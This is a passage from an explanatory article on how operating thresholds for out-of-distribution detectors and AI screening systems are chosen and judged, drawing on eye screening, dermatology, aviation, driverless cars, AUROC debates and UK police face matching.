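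Deployed systems still commonly reject images as ungradable. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, evaluated Google's system after it had screened more than 600,000 people there. In a random sample of 4,537 patients, it could not grade 20.9% of the images, compared with 13.1% for human graders. The system's rate was 32.5% for patients over 60 and 14.9% for younger ones. Google had set the quality threshold high to make the diagnoses more accurate, and Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle set its own threshold. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found rates between 3% and 24% in several deployed systems, and one study in which the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%.

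The Indian clinics referred every patient whose image the system rejected. Partly because of this, they referred all 146 patients in the sample who had severe or proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stages. With only 146 such patients, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5%.

A system can also reject too few images. At an Indian public health centre described in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them because of cataracts. The software rejected only four of the 50 and none of those with cataracts. Its coverage was high, at 99.5%, partly because it graded eyes with cataracts when those patients needed to see a doctor.

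### The price of a miss and of a referral

Screening tests people without symptoms, most of whom are healthy. A positive result leads to another examination, so a false positive takes time and causes worry but should not lead to unnecessary treatment. Abràmoff and colleagues therefore call sensitivity the safety criterion. A patient the system wrongly clears goes home without treatment, and Brant and colleagues report that half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years.

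In diagnosis, a doctor may use the result to choose a treatment, such as laser surgery on the retina. A false positive can then harm the patient directly, so specificity also becomes a safety matter. The probability that a positive result is correct also depends on how common the disease is among the patients tested. In the Indian sample, 3.7% of patients had severe or proliferative disease, and only about half of the system's positive results for it were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 95% would be correct in an eye hospital where 40% of patients had such disease.

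How much a false alarm matters also depends on who has to deal with it. In England, a trained grader could check the images that the software flags before anyone sends the patient to a hospital. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested eight commercial systems for this role on the same images from about 200,000 screening appointments in London. They invited 25 companies, but some did not take part, including the makers of IDx-DR and the Google system. "Referable" in the table means disease for which the programme would send a patient to a hospital.

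| System | Referable disease flagged | Flagged without referable disease | All appointments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

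The English programme expects its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only Remidio would meet both standards. But the specificity standard exists to prevent unnecessary hospital visits, and here a false alarm takes up a grader's time instead. Six systems pass on sensitivity alone, and the programme has to decide how much grading it can handle.

EyeArt would send graders about 52,000 more appointments than MONA and catch about 3,400 more cases of referable disease, or one for every 15 extra appointments. A programme should prefer EyeArt if missing such a case is worse than grading 15 more sets of images. Net-benefit curves, a standard tool in medical statistics, show this kind of trade-off. The choice also depends on which cases the software misses. MONA flagged 96.8% of proliferative disease, and most of its misses were mild retinopathy with signs of damage near the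 centre of the retina.

The published rates also imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of the roughly 5,600 appointments that human graders found ungradable, while MONA flagged about 36%. The sensitivities in the table exclude these appointments, so a buyer who compared only sensitivities would miss this difference.

Researchers at Google scored an OOD detector for skin photographs by giving different errors different penalties. *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (Guha Roy and Ren, 2022) describes a classifier for 26 common skin conditions that should abstain on rarer ones. A wrong label adds a penalty of 1, whether the condition is common or rare, and abstaining on a common condition adds 0.5. The researchers' method had a lower total penalty than the baseline at every threshold they tried.

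Under Chow's rule, these penalties mean the system should abstain on a common condition only if its answer is more likely wrong than right. That may be reasonable for telling two harmless rashes apart, but few dermatologists would accept it for a possible melanoma. The test set also overrepresents rare conditions, which make up 44% of its images, compared with about 20% of cases in an earlier dermatology study. Guha Roy and Ren call the penalties simplifications, and a clinic could replace them with its own.

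### Ink that detectors overlook

A detector's average performance over many kinds of unfamiliar image can hide poor performance on the kind a clinic sees every day. Doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion before photographing it. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) tested how well 40 detectors detect such marks when a classifier has been trained on ink-free images to tell malignant from benign lesions. Most detectors did better when the ink was red, like the lesions, than when it was green, purple or black.

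The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. The nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was 85.6% with red ink and 70.1% with the other colours. This is surprising because black ink looks less like skin than red ink does, so it should be easier to notice. When ink marks or colour charts did not resemble the lesion, detectors that measure distances between features lost 7.1 points on average, while those based on the classifier's output lost 1.5 points.

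The same team checked that colour was responsible. They digitally recoloured the charts in some of the photographs, and the detectors again did better with lesion-like colours. With chest X-rays, they trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart, which normally looks bright, and added small squares to the test images. The detector detected bright squares more easily than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, it detected dark squares more easily.

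Many distance detectors barely react to an unusual colour, probably because colour varies a lot among the training pictures and these detectors give little weight to features that vary a lot. Removing the five directions most sensitive to colour narrowed the gap for several of these detectors. Training the classifier on pictures with randomly altered colours helped some detectors and made others worse.

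The overlooked marks matter to patients because the classifier's accuracy was 20 points lower on pictures with purple ink than on ordinary ones, and nine points lower with black ink. A clinic that marks lesions in purple should test the detector on its own marked photographs. An average over all inks, or a good result with red ink, could make an unsafe detector look safe for those photographs.

### What the FDA asks for

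The FDA authorised IDx-DR specifically to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial endpoints of 85% and 82.5% applied to that use. They are minimum standards for a product, and a clinic cannot determine from them whether the product suits its patients, cameras or supply of specialists.

The company also had to lock the system, including its threshold, before the trial began. This stops anyone from choosing a threshold afterwards to make the results look better, but it means the evidence applies only to that threshold. If a clinic changes the threshold, as Poschkamp and colleagues did, it needs new evidence that the system still works.

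Accuracy in a trial does not guarantee better care. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that the standards for FDA clearance focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require AI systems to improve patients' outcomes. The invisible gorilla paper notes that more recent American and European guidance stresses the need to handle out-of-distribution inputs.

In their guiding principles on good machine learning practice, first published in 2021, the FDA and the British and Canadian regulators recommend monitoring the performance of deployed models. The principles set no numerical limit at which a company must withdraw or retrain a model. Brant and colleagues cite the principles in arguing for monitoring, and they want companies to publish the results. They believe theirs was the first large published analysis of this kind for an authorised eye-screening system, seven years after the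 FDA authorised IDx-DR.

Google's procedure shows how hard a limit would be to enforce. About once a quarter, the company drew a random sample of images, and three ophthalmologists graded each one. Over four and a half years, the published sample included 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease, or about eight per quarter. If the system's sensitivity for these patients fell from 97% to 85%, more than one in four quarterly samples would still contain no missed cases. To notice such a fall quickly, the company would have to add images from patients already diagnosed by specialists with severe disease.

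## What do aviation, road transport and defence require?

An aircraft on a runway or a car on a motorway needs an answer almost immediately, so a detector that rejects an input can itself cause an accident. A hospital can send a rejected photograph to a doctor and ask the patient to wait. Because of this time pressure, engineers in aviation and road transport first define the conditions in which a system may operate and then decide what a detector has to catch, while defence testers tend to start with the data.

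### Stated conditions of use

The written conditions are called the operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry. Torens and Gupta (2025), at the German Aerospace Center, list typical entries for an aircraft: a range of altitudes, lighting, rain, snow and fog, and a geofence marking the permitted area. An ODD could also limit flights to between 10 am and 2 pm.

An ODD records a decision about use, while a training distribution depends on the data collected, so the two can differ. A car's ODD may permit light snow although its training pictures contain almost none, and pictures from outside the ODD can look just like the training pictures. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that may drive only in Munich. An ordinary OOD detector is unlikely to tell a street in Munich from one in another German city, but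 a GPS receiver can.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed breakdown for aviation. Its example is a network that helps an aircraft during take-off. The network's operational design domain (ODD) has two parameters, speed (Mach 0 to 0.4) and altitude (sea level to 15,000 feet).

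| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD and recorded correctly | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level |
| Feasible corner case | At a corner of the ODD | Mach 0.4 at sea level |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft |
| Inlier | Appears to be inside because of a data error | The same outlier, recorded as 2,000 ft |
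| Novelty | Inside by the listed parameters, but outside if the list were complete | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

A range check detects the outlier but not the inlier or the novelty. Detecting the inlier requires a second, independent altitude reading for comparison. The novelty is harder to detect because air temperature affects the Mach number but is not a parameter in the ODD. Kaakai and colleagues argue that if the system could detect such data, engineers would already have added the missing parameter.

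That argument is convincing for a network that receives only two numbers. But a camera picture contains much more than the listed parameters, so a detector might notice smoke over a runway even if nobody had thought to list it. This is a good reason to use an OOD detector as well as range checks, though it doesn't show how often the detector would succeed.

In defence, the library DataEval, developed with support from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, identifies shift by comparing data with a reference data set. Its documentation page *Distribution Shift* gives the example of a vehicle detector trained mostly on clear daytime pictures and then used in heavy fog. Fog counts as a shift because the reference set contains little of it, whether or not the mission plan allows for fog.

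### Who sets the limits

In aviation, the limits start with the operator's needs. Kaakai and colleagues describe how engineers turn those needs into an operational domain for the whole aircraft and then assign part of that domain to each component. A network inside a component can have a narrower domain than the component does. In the take-off example, the component should work from 1,300 feet below sea level, but there are too few data from such low airfields, so the network may be used only from sea level up. The component has to handle the lower airfields in some other way.

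The limits can also be wrong for a particular user. Heavy cargo aircraft, for example, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a manufacturer that set its limit there has to exclude them or raise the limit to, say, Mach 0.5, with data and tests to support the change.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, by the American research team of Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), gives a longer list of people who should agree on the conditions, including the customer, safety engineers, AI engineers and representatives of the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work, but the paper is not FAA policy.

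The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, is still writing its rules for AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026) describes a November 2025 proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI and the draft guidance that accompanied it in June 2026. EASA wants evidence that a system works safely "within its declared operational domain", and more evidence when the risk is higher or people rely more on the system. It does not propose a single accuracy threshold for all of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

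Developers may find EASA's framework too abstract. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises it for giving limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for a network and its data.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) are writing a more practical document, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It covers networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change in service, up to design assurance level C. The levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and the two bodies' target dates for publication range from June to the end of 2026.

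For cars, the manufacturer declares the operational design domain (ODD) and has to show that the system stays within it. ISO 21448, the international standard on safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works but the software mistakes a lorry for the sky. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers then try to reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous situations. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components. Neither document sets one error rate for every vehicle, so the developer has to choose and defend a target.

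In defence, the user makes more of the decision. The January 2023 version of the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires a weapon to stay within limits of time, area and other conditions that match the intentions of its commander and operator. DataEval's documentation likewise leaves people to judge whether a detected shift matters for operations.

Even so, some of DataEval's defaults amount to a universal tolerance. In a very large batch of pictures, any tiny difference becomes statistically significant. To prevent this, one of its tests never counts a batch as more than 75 pictures. The test scores pictures by how badly another network reconstructs them. With that cap, it raises an alarm only if the average score moves by at least about 0.2 standard deviations. A user who can tolerate losing two points of accuracy would get the same alarm as one who can tolerate losing ten,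 and neither could tell from it how much accuracy had been lost.

### After the flag

Kaakai and colleagues list several responses to a flagged input. The aircraft can block it, replace it with another value or pass the task to a conventional program. All of these require something else on board that can perform the task.

Paul and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line after touchdown, with no other system to fall back on. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates how far the aircraft is from the line and at what angle it is pointing. A filter in front of each network blocks out-of-distribution pictures, and the network then gives no estimate. The team rates the loss of all three estimates as catastrophic, the same rating it gives to dangerously wrong ones, so a false alarm can be as serious as a missed detection.

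Three cameras help only if their filters do not fail together. Suppose each filter wrongly blocks one picture in 1,000. If the errors were independent, all three filters would block at once one time in a billion. But a low sun or a wet runway affects all the cameras together, and if one such cause accounted for every error, the aircraft would lose all three answers one time in 1,000.

The filter also doesn't catch familiar pictures that the network handles badly. The team trained its network on about equal numbers of simulated morning, afternoon, night and cloudy landings. Its average squared error was 15.7 at night and between 2.7 and 3.7 in the other conditions. Night pictures are in-distribution, so the filter is not meant to block them. The system's main requirement, to compute the angle to the runway, has no stated tolerance, so it cannot be used to decide whether the system may land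 at night.

The flight computer must also announce a failure if the three networks' answers disagree for ten cycles in a row. This catches one network that goes wrong differently from the others, but it would miss the same mistake made by three similar networks, because their answers would agree.

A car on a motorway has the same difficulty, with more traffic around it. If the software stopped producing output, the car would keep moving at speed with nobody steering. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) list the alternatives in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*: slow down, switch to a simpler program with proven safety, ask the driver to take over, or carry out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

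Under UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, a car whose driver ignores a request to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the manoeuvre should normally need, it takes another nine seconds and 160 metres to stop. The system that raised the alarm must still find the lane throughout those 19 seconds.

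A flag on a motorway is therefore useful only if it comes early or if the car can still drive adequately on flagged inputs. AUROC measures neither, as the simulated spacecraft's late alarms showed. A driverless robotaxi also has nobody to hand over to.

Defence systems vary more. An analyst sorting pictures can look at flagged ones later, and DataEval's documentation recommends human review for this kind of use. Under the American directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or request the operator's input before continuing.

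### What a detector can contribute to a safety argument

Before a vehicle goes on the road, its developers have to argue that it is safe enough. An assurance case is that argument in writing, with a main claim, its evidence and its assumptions. Kläs and colleagues worked out how much an out-of-distribution detector can add to an assurance case.

One example is a network that recognises stop signs on German public roads. The dangerous failure is missing a stop sign without warning that the answer is doubtful. The target is to show, with 99.99% confidence, that the probability of this failure is less than 0.002. To meet it on 100,000 test pictures of stop signs, the network may miss at most 148 without warning.

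This test covers only conditions inside the ODD. A car may also cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test all such conditions in a representative way, so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that the network fails on every input from outside. They then allow credit for anything at run time that demonstrably catches failures. The highest failure rate that the network may have inside its ODD is

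limit = (0.002 − p · (1 − d)) / (1 − p − s)

Here p is the share of inputs from outside the ODD, d is the share of those inputs that the system catches, and s is the share of the network's failures inside the ODD that the system catches.

| Assumptions | Limit inside the ODD |
|---|---|
| The car never leaves the ODD | 0.0020 |
| 0.05% of inputs come from outside | 0.0015 |
| A monitor also catches at least 30% of failures inside | 0.0021 |
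| A GPS check also catches 99% of inputs from outside Germany, which make up half of all outside inputs | 0.0025 |

In the example, the monitor in the third row caught 85 of about 200 failures, or 42%. It is credited with a detection rate of only 30%, the lowest rate compatible with so small a sample at 99.99% confidence.

An OOD detector that assesses the pictures themselves gets no credit. Its developers can measure how often it raises a false alarm inside the ODD, where they have plenty of pictures, but they cannot measure what share of pictures from outside it would catch, because they have no representative sample of those. They can show that one detector beats another on a particular set of outliers, but not what share of outliers either will detect on the road. Kläs and colleagues still recommend such detectors as a last line of defence.

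Detectors with AUROCs of 99% and 70% therefore both add nothing to the calculation, and a plain GPS check adds more than either. The developers can, however, measure the drawbacks of both detectors' false alarms.

The argument seems right about unforeseen conditions but too strict about foreseen ones. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could collect pictures from outside the ODD by first selling the cameras as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners use in all weathers. Later it upgrades the cars to automated driving and restricts the ODD, for example by excluding snow. By then it has real pictures of snow from its own fleet and can measure how many the detector flags. It still has no pictures of things that don't exist yet, such as a road sign that Germany will introduce in five years.

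Cheng and colleagues also say that a safety-critical detector must accept only inputs inside the ODD and that the network's error rate on accepted inputs must stay below a limit set in advance. Both conditions concern the whole system in one kind of use, and a high AUROC guarantees neither. But a detector that rejects every input meets both conditions, so a car on a motorway also needs a limit on false alarms.

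In defence, an opponent can change the share p in the formula. That share is estimated from past use and expert judgment, but an enemy who learns that camouflage netting confuses a classifier will use more netting. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023), at the American weapons laboratory Sandia, therefore recommend in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that testers attack the system as well as measure it. One weakness they list is that an attacker may be able to change a threshold stored in a settings file. The operating threshold would then offer no protection, however well the developers chose it.

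The Sandia team wants the testers to be independent of both the developers and the people who run the mission, so that no tester has a career reason to be lenient. The testers compare the training data with data from where the system will be used, retrain and retest the model themselves if they can, and record its limits and the ways it fails. Their report describes how each weakness affects the system's ability to serve its purpose, but sets no pass mark.

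### Three thousand trials without a failure

The number of tests needed to support a limit follows from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.1%, that chance must be at most 5% when p is exactly 0.1%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

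About 3,000 trials are enough if there are no failures. One failure raises the number to about 4,750. The 99.99% confidence in the stop-sign example requires about 9,200 trials without a failure.

This is manageable for a classifier, but the permitted failure rates for road vehicles and aircraft components are far lower. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) cites targets of one failure in 100 million driving hours for road vehicles and one in a billion flight hours for each key component of an aircraft. By the same calculation, showing that a vehicle meets the road target takes about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years to reach that figure, and 34 years to reach the three billion hours required for the aircraft component.

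Judging a vehicle's image classifier also requires converting its error rate per picture into errors per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so an error rate of 0.1% gives 108 errors an hour. Most of these may be harmless because the system can correct them using the next picture or detect them using another sensor. The number a vehicle can tolerate depends on the rest of its design, so two manufacturers can reasonably set different limits for the same classifier.

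Goldman and Tsotsos raise a more basic objection, that the calculation holds only if the trials are a random sample of what the system will meet. Developers usually collect test pictures by searching the web or driving where it is convenient. Three thousand pictures from one sunny afternoon would satisfy the formula but show very little about how the system performs in other conditions, and more pictures of the same kind would not help. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that developers should examine how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on its accuracy.

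They allow for exceptions. If a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year, and its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. A vehicle fleet that records everything on its normal routes comes close to having such a sample. These samples can support claims about one user's conditions, which are easier to defend than claims about all users. They can also support claims about false alarms, since nearly everything in them is ordinary.

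### California's freeway ban on Waymo

A regulator may act on one kind of failure even when a company's average record is good. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and by its own comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a section of Highway 101 near San Francisco that was closed for construction, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV's reason, quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), was an "imminent hazard to public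 safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working. Waymo pointed out that there had been no injuries or collisions.

Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars respond to construction zones. The DMV noted that the new incident happened despite earlier restrictions and corrections. After the ban, Waymo also stopped freeway driving in its other markets, but its taxis continued to run on ordinary streets. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the cars had been able to use freeways in five areas.

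In effect, the DMV shrank Waymo's ODD. It is unclear from the reports whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and responded badly, so the case is not evidence about any particular detector, but it does show how little can be learned about a rare condition from an average. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and driverless cars have 0.20, or 80% fewer. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 passes a construction closure, where the cars have injury crashes at 100 times the average human rate. Those miles would add only 0.01 crashes per million miles to the cars' overall rate, which would still be 79% below the human rate.

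Passengers and road workers could reasonably want different things from the DMV. The freeway ban could lead to more injuries overall if people drive themselves instead of taking a Waymo, and if Waymo's safety advantage holds on freeways too. An average over all of Waymo's driving cannot show whether it does. The road workers did not choose to take part, and they face the one kind of failure that Waymo had tried and failed to correct.

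To return to the freeways, Waymo must give the DMV sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. "Sufficient" could mean very different amounts of testing, depending on the error rate allowed. To show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 100, the company would need about 300 encounters without an error. For one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000. The encounters would have to be with different closures, because cars that drive into the same one, as three did on Highway 101, may all have made the same mistake.

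## What speaks against letting the end user decide?

A standard chosen by the user can leave out people who are affected by the detector's errors, such as the road workers near Waymo's cars. It also makes research results hard to compare, and it requires users to know things about their own work that many don't.

### Results that others can compare

Researchers who publish a detector cannot know who will later use it. If one paper reports how much its detector's errors would harm a skin clinic, and another reports the harm to an internet provider, nobody can tell which detector is better. Papers already use different data sets, and letting each assume a different user would make their results even harder to compare. Researchers could also pick the user who makes their method look best.

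AUROC avoids both problems, because anyone with the same scores gets the same number. Users may also lose little by relying on a common ranking. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's experiments, the best detector on one summary measure was usually also among the best at a fixed threshold.

These are good reasons to publish a common measure, but it may not be neutral between users. In *Measuring classifier performance*, the statistician David Hand (2009) argued that AUROC contains a hidden assumption about how serious each kind of error is, and that this assumption changes from one classifier to the next. His argument covers any program that sorts inputs into two classes by a score, including OOD detectors.

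### What AUROC assumes about costs

Let *c* be the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm. It is 0.5 when the two are equally bad and 0.8 when a miss is four times as bad. If a share π of the inputs is OOD, the average loss at threshold *t* is

loss(t) = c · π · miss rate(t) + (1 − c) · (1 − π) · false-alarm rate(t)

Every value of *c* has a threshold that minimizes this loss, and a threshold also implies a value of *c*. If 80% of the inputs with a score of exactly 0.60 are ordinary, then 0.60 is the right threshold for a user with *c* = 0.8, because flagging such inputs causes a false alarm four times as often as it prevents a miss.

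Hand showed that AUROC can be calculated by taking the smallest loss for each kind of user and averaging over users:

average smallest loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

The problem with that average is that it weights the values of *c* differently for each detector. Each threshold counts in proportion to how many inputs receive that score, and the value of *c* that goes with it depends on the mix of inputs there. Both the number and the mix vary by detector. In one of Hand's examples, two classifiers have the same AUROC of 0.75, but users who think the two errors equally serious get about 70% of the weight for one classifier and none for the other. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

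He proposed the H measure, which uses one distribution of *c* for every classifier. By default the weight is 6c(1 − c), which is highest for users who consider the errors equally bad and falls to zero at the extremes. On a small set of bank customers, AUROC and H ranked two classifiers differently (AUROC 0.567 and 0.591, H 0.038 and 0.035). Both classifiers were so poor that the difference hardly matters in practice, but the example shows that the choice of measure can change the ranking.

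The H measure applies the same weights to every classifier, but those weights count some users more than others. By default, users for whom a miss is at least 100 times as bad as a false alarm get about 0.03% of the total weight, so a clinic worried about melanoma would have almost no influence on the result. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later revised the default in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012). Hand advised researchers who know something about how bad each kind of error is to use that knowledge, and to report the standard version as well so that others can compare.

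Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defend AUROC. They point out that its usual meaning, the probability that a random pair is in the right order, does not depend on the classifier. Hand's objection concerns only its use as an average of losses, and it depends on every user choosing the best threshold. Real users may not know how to find that threshold, or may find it on one dataset and then apply it to another.

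Flach and colleagues therefore let the threshold be the score of a randomly chosen input. They also combine *c* and π into one number, the skew:

z = c · π / (c · π + (1 − c) · (1 − π))

The skew is the share of the possible losses that would come from misses. If all skews are equally likely, then

expected loss = (1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

AUROC is the only part of this formula that depends on the classifier, so a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss. A perfect detector still has an expected loss of 1/4, because a randomly chosen threshold is often a bad one.

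The defence works mathematically, but it assumes an odd user. The clinic's ten photographs, scored by origin, allow 11 positions for the threshold, and the average loss over all positions and all skews is 0.33. Fixing the threshold at 0.28 reduces the average loss to 0.17. A clinic that chose its threshold with any care would do much better than the user implied by AUROC, though probably not as well as the user Hand assumes, who never makes a mistake.

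Hand and his critics agree that averaging over users requires an assumption about who the users are. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) therefore recommend choosing thresholds by the method that fits what is known about the conditions of use, then comparing the expected losses. AUROC remains useful for comparing how well detectors rank inputs, but it does not determine which detector a particular clinic should buy.

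### Curves for a whole range of users

Researchers who don't know the user can still show how a detector would serve many different users. Suppose a clinic's classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs, and we compare two detectors, each with a fixed threshold, for catching the errors. A "miss" is a wrong answer that the detector accepts, and a "false alarm" is a right answer that it flags.

- Detector A catches 60 errors and raises 30 false alarms.
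- Detector B catches 90 errors and raises 210 false alarms.

Medical statisticians would calculate the net benefit, which is the number of errors caught minus the number of false alarms, after multiplying the false alarms by a weight *w*. The weight is the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. (They usually also divide by the number of cases, here 1,000.)

| Harm of a false alarm relative to a miss | A | B | Review every photograph |
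|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 59.7 | 87.9 | 91 |
| 1/10 | 57 | 69 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 45 | −15 | −350 |

A net-benefit curve plots these values for every weight. B is better than A if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is more than 69 times as bad, the clinic should ignore both detectors and review everything. At a weight of 1/2, B's net benefit is negative, so the clinic would be better off without it.

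Users who find it hard to compare harms can instead set the weight by choosing the chance of error at which they would review a case. A clinic that would review a photograph once the chance of an error reached 10% accepts nine unnecessary reviews to catch one error, so its weight is 1/9.

Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte developed in machine learning, show the same choice with the skew *z* on the horizontal axis. Each threshold gives a straight line:

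cost = z · miss rate + (1 − z) · false-alarm rate

A misses 40% of the errors and flags 3.3% of the right answers, while B misses 10% and flags 23.3%. Their lines cross at z = 0.4. At z = 0.2 the cost is 0.11 for A and 0.21 for B, and at z = 0.8 it is 0.33 for A and 0.13 for B. If a detector has an adjustable threshold, each setting adds a line, and the cost curve follows whichever line is lowest at each z.

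Because *z* depends on both the classifier's error rate and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, clinics whose classifiers fail at different rates can use the same plot. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, *z* is 0.25 for a clinic where 10% of the classifier's answers are wrong and 0.5 for one where 25% are. The first clinic should choose detector A and the second detector B, provided each detector has the same miss and false-alarm rates at both clinics.

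A detector that catches 90% of errors on ordinary photographs may catch far fewer when the errors involve purple ink, and reweighting the costs will not reveal this. Flach and colleagues note that cost curves are optimistic because the lower edge assumes the best threshold at every point. Both curves also treat all misses as equally bad, so a clinic that cares more about melanomas than warts needs a separate curve for melanomas.

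The curves do meet the demand for comparable results, though. Two researchers who plot them from the same test data will get the same curves, and a user can find the relevant part later. Flach and colleagues showed that the H measure is a variant of the area under a cost curve, so anyone who wants a single number can still calculate one.

### Users who do not know what they need

Hand considers it extremely difficult to determine how much worse one type of error is than another, even in financial services, where one might expect it to be easy. The share of OOD inputs is often just as uncertain. For example, a clinic that has never checked for strange photographs doesn't know how many it receives. If asked for a requirement, such a user may make up a number.

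As with the machine-fault detectors, a range is often enough to choose a detector. If the clinic's staff think a miss is between 20 and 50 times as bad as a false alarm, B is the right choice and they don't need to agree on the exact value. If they put it between three and ten, the range includes the break-even value of six, so neither detector is clearly better and they should decide on other grounds, such as how many reviews they can manage. A common standard would leave this uncertainty in place and apply one value to everyone, including users for whom it is wrong.

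A user can also adjust the requirement to suit the product. Suppose the clinic has already paid for detector A and then learns that it misses 40% of the errors. The manager can decide that the clinic only ever needed to catch 60%, and nobody could tell from the number alone whether that was a genuine requirement. The company has the same incentive when it recommends a requirement to customers.

Writing down the requirement and the reason for it before the test, as in a medical trial, makes this harder. The written reason matters as much as the timing, because another person can check it. If the requirement is to catch at least 90% of errors because one doctor can review 300 photographs a week, someone else can check whether that reason holds, which they couldn't do if they were given only the 90%.

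Committees that write common standards face the same temptation. If companies help choose the minimum, they have a strong incentive to propose one that their current products pass.

### The UK police and their match threshold

British police changed the threshold on a face-matching program, saw how this affected their work and changed it back. The program is not an OOD detector, so the case is not evidence of how well any OOD detector works. It is relevant to who should choose an operating threshold when errors affect people other than the user.

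Police forces use the program to identify people in images from sources such as CCTV and doorbell cameras. It compares each image with about 19 million custody photographs and returns those whose similarity score is above a threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month. If the person is not in the database, the program should return no photographs, and a low threshold makes a false match more likely.

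The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database, and the share that returned somebody else when the person was not in it.

| Threshold | Right person found | False candidate: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
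|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
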